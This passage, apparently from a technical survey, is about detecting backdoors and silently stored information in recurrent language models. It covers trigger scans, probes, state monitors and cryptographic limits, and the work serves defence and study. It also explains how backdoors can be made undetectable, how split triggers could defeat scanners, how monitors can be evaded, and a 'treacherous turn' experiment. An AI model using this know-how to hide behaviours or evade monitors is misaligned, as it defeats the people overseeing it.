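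These probes need examples of the trigger, which an examiner usually won't have. Another attempt in the same programme relied on less prior information. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many separate features, to look for features specific to the backdoor in a question-answering model. The result was unclear because features in several layers shifted when the trigger was present, but also shifted for harmless text.

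*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a known trigger. The method trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden rule. A large difference between the two models on a new prompt then indicates that the suspect is computing something the copy never learned.

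One test model produces a Voldemort quotation when a user gushes about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the gap was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On related prompts that do not trigger the behaviour, it was still 3.7 standard deviations above that average. For a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. A rule in the weights can thus disturb a model's activity on prompts similar to its trigger, so an examiner might notice the rule without having the exact trigger.

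That chance depends on having prompts on topics close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on topics close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would include some. This assumption might fail for a narrower or stranger trigger condition.

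Haselhorst and colleagues compare layer activations at the end of each prompt. A recurrent model could defeat this comparison in a way that experiments on these transformers do not test. If an earlier sentence had stored a value along a silent direction, the activations would be the same as without that sentence, so comparing them would not reveal the value. Asking about a topic close to the read trigger might help, but only if the prompt also contained the input that writes the value. Short, unrelated prompts would rarely contain both.

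Researchers deliberately created all these dispositions. TrojAI offers a small negative result on whether training can produce one unintentionally. Reese and colleagues tried to induce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an agent hides an undesirable behaviour until its observers can no longer stop it. They built a few simple environments where such a turn would earn more reward, with a signal representing the observer. Ordinary reinforcement learning never produced the turn in these environments, although it was easy to train in deliberately. Results from such simple environments are weak evidence about more capable systems.

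### "Quirky" models and where their probes read

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that most interpretability methods were developed on transformers, and that earlier work has not addressed how recurrent models store and update information in their states. One study did extend a conditional-behaviour experiment to Mamba, starting from the "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023).

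A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model judges whether a sum is right. For Bob, it should accept a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it should accept 12 + 7 = 19 for Alice but 12 + 7 = 29 for Bob. The question is whether the model still represents the correct answer when it has to compute something different for Bob.

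Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In transformers, the best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between a truthful and an untruthful predictor, and 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. So the correct answer was often available in the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. An anomaly detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

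In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated this with eleven quirky versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a transformer of similar size. A difference-in-means probe trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones scored an average of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. The corresponding anomaly detectors scored 0.82 and 0.85.

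For logistic regression on contrast pairs (copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers), the paper's summary table lists 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer. But the transformer's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71, so Mamba's large advantage in the table is probably due to a copying error.

The results also varied widely between tasks. On hard addition questions in Bob's prompts, Mamba's own answers scored 0.31 against the correct labels, which is worse than guessing, as intended. The difference-in-means probe scored 0.73 on the same questions. The probe scored 0.98 on sentiment, but near 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squares, which is no better than guessing.

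These probes read the residual stream, not the recurrent state. The information they found had therefore either already passed through some layer's readout or never been in the state, and the later layers failed to turn it into the right answer. A silent direction leaves the residual stream unchanged, so no probe there can recover its content unless another part of the model carries a copy. The quirky results thus show that Mamba can represent an answer it does not give, but they do not show whether its state holds anything unread.

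The prompts bear more directly on input-conditional observability than the probes do. In the template for one task, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, the name comes first and the question follows. Mamba has no attention cache, so its state must hold something about the name while it reads the question. In the addition template, the sum comes first and the name appears just before the answer, so the state has to hold the sum, or facts derived from it, until the name arrives and determines which answer the model gives. In both templates, the model has to use stored information after a later input arrives. Comparing the model's outputs before that input arrives would show how well the stored information is hidden, but Paulo and colleagues measured only the final answers and the probe results.

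They did intervene on the recurrent state in another experiment, which they call state steering. They average the state over examples that show some behaviour, subtract the average over examples that don't, and add the difference to the state of a running model. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the states produced by an instruction to write in French and one to write in English. They added half of this difference to the state of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV just before it began a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French.

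This is in effect a write trigger applied by hand. A single change to the state altered the output from the first words onward, so at least part of the added difference lay along directions that ordinary tokens read. The rest may have lain along directions that no token in the story read, in which case the story would have been the same without it. Paulo and colleagues leave extracting hidden knowledge directly from the state to future work.

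## Tests that look for the unmasking input

A state direction that has no effect on the output for ordinary text might still affect it for other text, so an examiner has to search for such text. Part of this search takes fairly little work in Mamba-2, because one can record which state directions each token reads without knowing what the state holds.

### Scanning a corpus

A scan for reads of a direction v runs the model on a large collection of text, computes |v · C| at every token, and keeps the largest values with the passages that produced them. Unlike ablation, a scan doesn't need a text that also writes to v, because C doesn't depend on what the head has stored. If one text in 1,000 reads v, a scan of about 3,000 texts has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

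The largest value should be compared with what chance would produce. If C pointed in an unrelated random direction at each of a million tokens, its largest overlap with a fixed direction in 128 dimensions would be about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. A maximum of 0.4 would be unremarkable, but 0.9 would suggest that training had matched a query to the direction.

Even a strong read may have no effect, because the model may never write to v, the stored value may decay too soon, or the gate after the readout may be closed at that token. To check, one can put a value along v into the state just before the token the scan found and run the whole model from there.

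In the key-token layer from earlier, the readout depends only on the current token, so an examiner can try each of the 50,000 tokens once and will find that the key reads the second coordinate at full strength. If the key makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary text, a random sample of 50,000 tokens from that text would include it only about 5% of the time.

In the first layer of a Mamba-2 model, the short convolution by default makes C depend on the current token and the three before it, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The convolution adds one contribution from each token before the layer applies SiLU, so one can find the strongest positive read for a single coordinate by choosing the token with the largest contribution at each position. This takes 200,000 evaluations.

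For a weighted combination of coordinates, the same procedure gives only an upper limit, because the tokens that maximise one coordinate may not maximise another. If the limit is negligible, no text can make the layer read that direction, which a corpus scan can never establish. In practice, though, the limit will often be too loose to help.

In deeper layers, C depends on the whole text so far. Suppose the key reads the second coordinate only when a certain other token comes just before it. Testing each token by itself then gives zero every time, just as it would if no text could read the coordinate. Testing all pairs would work but take 2.5 billion attempts, and a condition on three tokens would take 125 trillion. A corpus scan still works in deeper layers because real text supplies the context, but it covers only the contexts in the corpus.

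Comparing v with each C can also mislead when a layer moves content between coordinates. The earlier tokens P and Q each swap the two coordinates and then read one of them. The scan finds a full-strength read of each coordinate, but the sequence P Q P Q never reveals one of the two starting values. Gated DeltaNet's writes also move content, so the scan would have to track how the direction changes as the layer processes each text.

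### Searching for an input

A test can search for an input that makes the hidden state affect the output, rather than rely on a corpus to contain one. Given a state change δ, the search looks for the input sequence u that maximizes δᵀW(u)δ, the total squared effect of δ on the outputs.

Control engineers design inputs in a similar way to detect faults. A fault may not show while a machine runs normally, so they add a small auxiliary signal that makes healthy and faulty machines respond measurably differently. In a neural network, the two machines correspond to the same network with and without δ in its state.

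The subtraction argument for fixed matrices shows when such a signal is useful. If a fault only adds a constant to the state of a linear system, the input cancels in the comparison and no signal helps. If the fault changes A or C, its effect depends on the state, which the input can influence, so a signal can help. A gated network resembles the second case because the input affects how δ evolves and reaches the output. One difference is that engineers can usually vary a signal smoothly, while a text can change only by whole tokens.

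In the key-token layer, every sequence without the key scores exactly zero, so the score doesn't show whether a sequence is close to a better one. In the bilinear version, an input u at step 50, which can be any real number, changes the output by 0.611u. But an optimiser that starts at u = 0 and follows the slope of the squared effect, 0.373u², won't move, because that slope is zero there. It has to start elsewhere or follow the slope of the effect itself.

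Recent searches for triggers in language models have mostly used transformers and differ in what the examiner is assumed to know. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the unwanted behaviour but not its trigger. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give a fixed reply when a prompt concerned certain subjects, in one case both fruit and snow sports. They then searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the reply on harmless prompts. In their best method, they built this change from a few features of a sparse autoencoder, hoping that the features' labels would describe the trigger.

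The top three features for the fruit-and-snow model included both fruit and snow. In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only its fixed reply. Qin used the features to choose test prompts and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but the features involved were unrelated to peanuts. It also found changes that made an unmodified model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but no Mars feature was among the ten strongest. A search over internal activity can therefore find a change that produces the behaviour but doesn't match the change the real trigger causes. Patching along a single direction carries the same risk.

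Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, assume that the examiner knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Their scanner relies on the model having memorised its backdoor training. When they give a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often recites training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, finds strings that recur, and tests short pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

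- the tokens of the prompt give little attention weight to the candidate
- the output becomes more predictable
- the model's usual answer becomes unlikely

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed sentence after the trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that write insecure code. In one of these, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

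The search is easier when inputs that only partly match the trigger also set off the backdoor. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

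Memorisation isn't guaranteed either. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of it in their own backdoored model, although their method, which matches a clean model's activity to the suspect model's, could strengthen that evidence. The method also ranks groups of ordinary prompts by how suspicious they are, which could give a search a starting point. On a scale where 1 means the top ten are ranked ideally, it scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.34 for the sleeper agent, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model to evade the method, they could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

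Separate write and read triggers in a recurrent model would be harder to find. A recited example might contain both, but the scanner tests pieces of at most ten tokens, so two triggers hundreds of tokens apart would never be in the same candidate. The read trigger might also fail if it came too long after the write trigger, because stored content decays. The attention sign has no direct equivalent in a purely recurrent model, but the other two require only the outputs.

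### Decoding the state directly

An examiner can also apply a probe, like those described earlier, directly to the recurrent state, without waiting for the information to reach the output. This requires states from texts where the examiner knows the answer, such as which of two names appeared.

Suppose half the texts make the key-token layer store 1 in its second coordinate and the other half make it store −1. A classifier can distinguish the two groups perfectly even if no text contains the key. But it would do equally well if the vocabulary had no key, so that the stored value could never reach an output. Decoding therefore shows that information is stored, but not that the network would ever use it.

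Large states also make it easy to find patterns that aren't there. The 64-by-128 state of one Mamba-2 head has 8,192 entries, enough for a linear classifier to separate a few hundred texts under almost any labeling. Testing on new texts catches this error. It also helps to train the same classifier on the states of a network with random weights, because even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of recent inputs.

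*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language. Removing features from the residual stream could suppress the change, and some selected features could produce it without the trigger.

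For a recurrent state, a classifier can find a direction that carries information, and a scan can find tokens that make the model read it. One can then run the model from two different stored values along that direction, with and without one of these tokens. If the outputs for the two values differ only when the token is present, the token unmasks the information stored in that direction.

### The brain's response to a neutral flash

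Neuroscientists have also looked for silent memories, but they can't inspect a brain's whole state. In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) tried to expose such memories with a neutral input, a flash that contained no information about what people were remembering.

In the first experiment, 30 people briefly saw two striped patterns, each at a random angle. A cue then showed which pattern they would need, so they could forget the other. After a delay, a high-contrast image, the same on every trial, flashed for a tenth of a second. A test pattern then appeared, and people judged whether it was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the one they remembered.

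The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). For each trial, they measured how much the pattern across electrodes differed from the patterns on other trials, grouped by angle. If the activity carried information about the angle, similar angles should produce similar patterns.

In the second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which one the researchers would test first. Before the first flash, the pattern to be tested second could no longer be decoded from the EEG voltage. A second flash came after the first test, when people needed to remember only the remaining pattern. The table gives p-values for average decoding between 100 and 500 milliseconds after each flash.

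| Experiment and flash | Pattern | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | Needed for the test | 0.004 |
| First experiment | Could be forgotten | 0.687 |
| Second experiment, first flash | Tested first | < 0.001 |
| Second experiment, first flash | Tested second | 0.045 |
| Second experiment, second flash | Tested second | 0.012 |
| Second experiment, second flash | Already tested | 0.112 |

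The flash revealed the patterns people still needed, including the one they weren't attending to, though the evidence for that one was weak. Wolff and colleagues compare the method to sonar and propose that the brain can store a memory in a temporary change to its circuits, perhaps the strength of connections between neurons, and that this change alters the response to the flash.

The activity after the flash didn't resemble the activity when people first saw the pattern, so the flash apparently didn't just replay the original response. In a third experiment, with 20 people, a flash up to half a second before the test had no detectable effect on accuracy. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the flash reveals the memory without changing it in any way that matters for behaviour. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* (Wolff, Ding and colleagues, 2015)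 describes an earlier version of the method, in which people remembered one pattern and saw the flash on only half the trials.

In a recurrence with fixed matrices, such a flash would reveal nothing, because it would have the same effect on the output whatever was in memory. If Wolff and colleagues are right, the brain is more like a gated network, where an input can change how stored information affects the response.

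### Were the memories silent?

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalysed the recordings and concluded that the unattended memories had been electrically active all along. Using alpha power (the strength of oscillations at 8 to 12 cycles per second) instead of voltage, they could decode the unattended pattern throughout the delay before the flash, but could not decode the pattern that people were free to forget.

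They also used more sensitive methods to look for the unattended pattern in the voltage. Smoothing the signal and pooling all the trials gave a result just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). In the half of the sessions with the clearest signals early in the delay, they could decode the pattern just before the flash (p = 0.039).

Barbosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of the flash that don't require silent storage. The flash may reduce random variation between trials, which makes a weak signal easier to detect, or it may strengthen a representation that is already active. When they simulated a network that stores memories silently in its connections, a neutral input increased the variation between trials, but in the EEG recordings the variation fell after the flash. In another study, the variation rose after magnetic pulses to the brain, so they accept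 that such pulses might reactivate silent memories.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that alpha power may track where people direct their attention, and that people could have remembered an angle as a location. In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew a comparison of the flash responses in sessions with clear and unclear signals, because its baseline already contained traces of the memory. They kept the finding that the unattended pattern was decodable before the flash.

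*Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*, a preregistered study, used colours, which are presumably harder to remember as locations. It reports that a flash revealed the colour the cue had not selected, while alpha power showed no sustained trace of it. This supports Wolff and colleagues, but the more cautious word "quiescent" allows for activity too weak for EEG to detect.

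The dispute is still open. *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* (Karabay, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two kinds of explanation, and *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression* adds that both could be correct.

In an artificial network, a researcher can settle the matter more directly by saving two states that differ only in what the network stored, running both forward on the same text, and comparing every output score. Comparing only the top predicted word could miss a weakly expressed difference. Barbosa and colleagues think the original analysis made this kind of error.

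The researcher can also restart from the two saved states and try every token in the vocabulary as the "flash". With 50,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 single-step runs and finds every token that immediately exposes the difference between the states in that context. It works for deeper layers too, since the saved state and any attention cache already hold the context. A single fixed flash is much less informative for Mamba-2, because each token reads only one direction of a head's state.

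### Monitoring the state during use

If the search for a trigger fails, one can still watch the hidden state while the model runs. In the LSTM agent described earlier, some units left their normal range after the trigger and stayed outside it. A monitor could learn each unit's normal range from ordinary runs and raise an alarm when a unit stays outside its range for several steps.

Such a monitor can detect a write along a silent direction before the content reaches the output, even when the trigger is unknown. It can't give advance warning of a rule in the weights, and it may miss a change in the hidden state that stays within the normal range.

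For a read trigger, a monitor can also track C and raise an alarm when a token reads a direction that ordinary tokens rarely read. In the key-token layer, this alarm comes at the key, in the same step as the changed output, so it can prevent the behaviour only if the system holds back each output until the check is complete.

Brief excursions outside the normal range would cause many false alarms. The LSTM agent has 96 units, so if each unit's normal range covers 99.9% of steps, a 30-step walk produces about 2.9 excursions on average. Raising the alarm only after a unit has been outside its range for ten steps should remove most of these false alarms, but by then the agent may have moved well towards the wrong destination.

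Some lasting changes are also harmless, such as a clean agent's memory that it is partway through a U-turn. False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. If one run in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also raises an alarm on 1% of the other runs, only about one alarm in 100 is real.

The empty grid is harder to score because the backdoored agent switched goals there without a trigger. An alarm would correctly indicate the goal switch, but it would count as a false positive in a test that checks only for the trigger.

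### Accurate estimates that lead to bad interventions

An accurate estimate of the state doesn't guarantee a good decision about what to do after an alarm. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) scores the accuracy of the estimate separately from the result of the action that follows from it. The benchmark borrows the term "observer" from control theory for anything that estimates an internal quantity.

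One part of the benchmark deals with repeated edits to a model's internal activity h along a direction d. Suppose the quantity to control is b_T + β_T · h, and the observer estimates it as b_E + β_E · h. Erramilli proves that if the estimate is correct at the start and β_E · d equals β_T · d, then it is correct everywhere the edits can reach, even if the observer has errors along directions they can't reach.

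An observer fitted on ordinary text can fail this condition along a silent direction. Suppose edits must raise the second coordinate from 0 to 1 so that the key-token layer outputs 1 when the key arrives. An observer that measures only the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly on ordinary tokens, but its reading stays at 0 however much the edits add to the second coordinate. If each edit adds 0.35 times the measured shortfall, which stays at 1, ten edits add 3.5, ignoring decay. The key then produces an output of about 3.5 instead of 1.

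Erramilli also derives a formula for the error that remains after a series of edits. It combines the error the observer still reports, its error at the start, and the difference between the expected and actual effects of an edit. The formula is exact for linear systems, and in small transformers its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final error.

In GPT-2 Small, observers that accounted for interactions between pairs of components predicted the effects of new interventions better, but didn't reliably choose better ones. Training an observer to predict the loss from each action reduced the loss by 18.5% compared with an observer that predicted average effects from the same features. In a safety task, a monitor that identified violations perfectly still used its limited interventions badly, because it didn't account for how serious each violation was. These experiments don't test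 recurrent state, but the same problem could arise with an alarm that reliably detects a stored value without predicting its consequences.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what any search for an unmasking input can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query it has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored version differs from the original.

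One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding a trigger without the secret key would mean forging a signature. The result assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which most cryptographers believe.

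A recurrent network could in principle store a message when it arrives and check its signature later. The stored message would then have no effect on the output until a valid signature arrived. The state would have input-conditional observability, but no efficient search using queries alone could find the unmasking input. Someone who inspected the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

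Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a narrower class of models, those that compute a fixed set of random features and train only the layer on top. A malicious trainer can choose the supposedly random features so that they contain a backdoor, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even by inspecting the weights. The proof assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard, and it doesn't cover networks that learn all their weights, such as LSTMs and Mamba.

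*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a task closer to monitoring. An attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger input and almost no others. The defender receives the function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. Because the trigger is random, the attacker can't pick the input that would be easiest to hide.

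They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that one can learn efficiently from examples. The defender trains a fresh copy on random inputs, which almost certainly don't include the trigger, and checks whether the copy agrees with the suspect function on the given input. This resembles the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, whose clean copy also fails to learn the hidden rule. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from.

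Both impossibility results are about backdoors an attacker could build. They don't show that ordinary training produces backdoors this hard to find, and in the experiments above, partial triggers and related prompts often revealed the backdoor.
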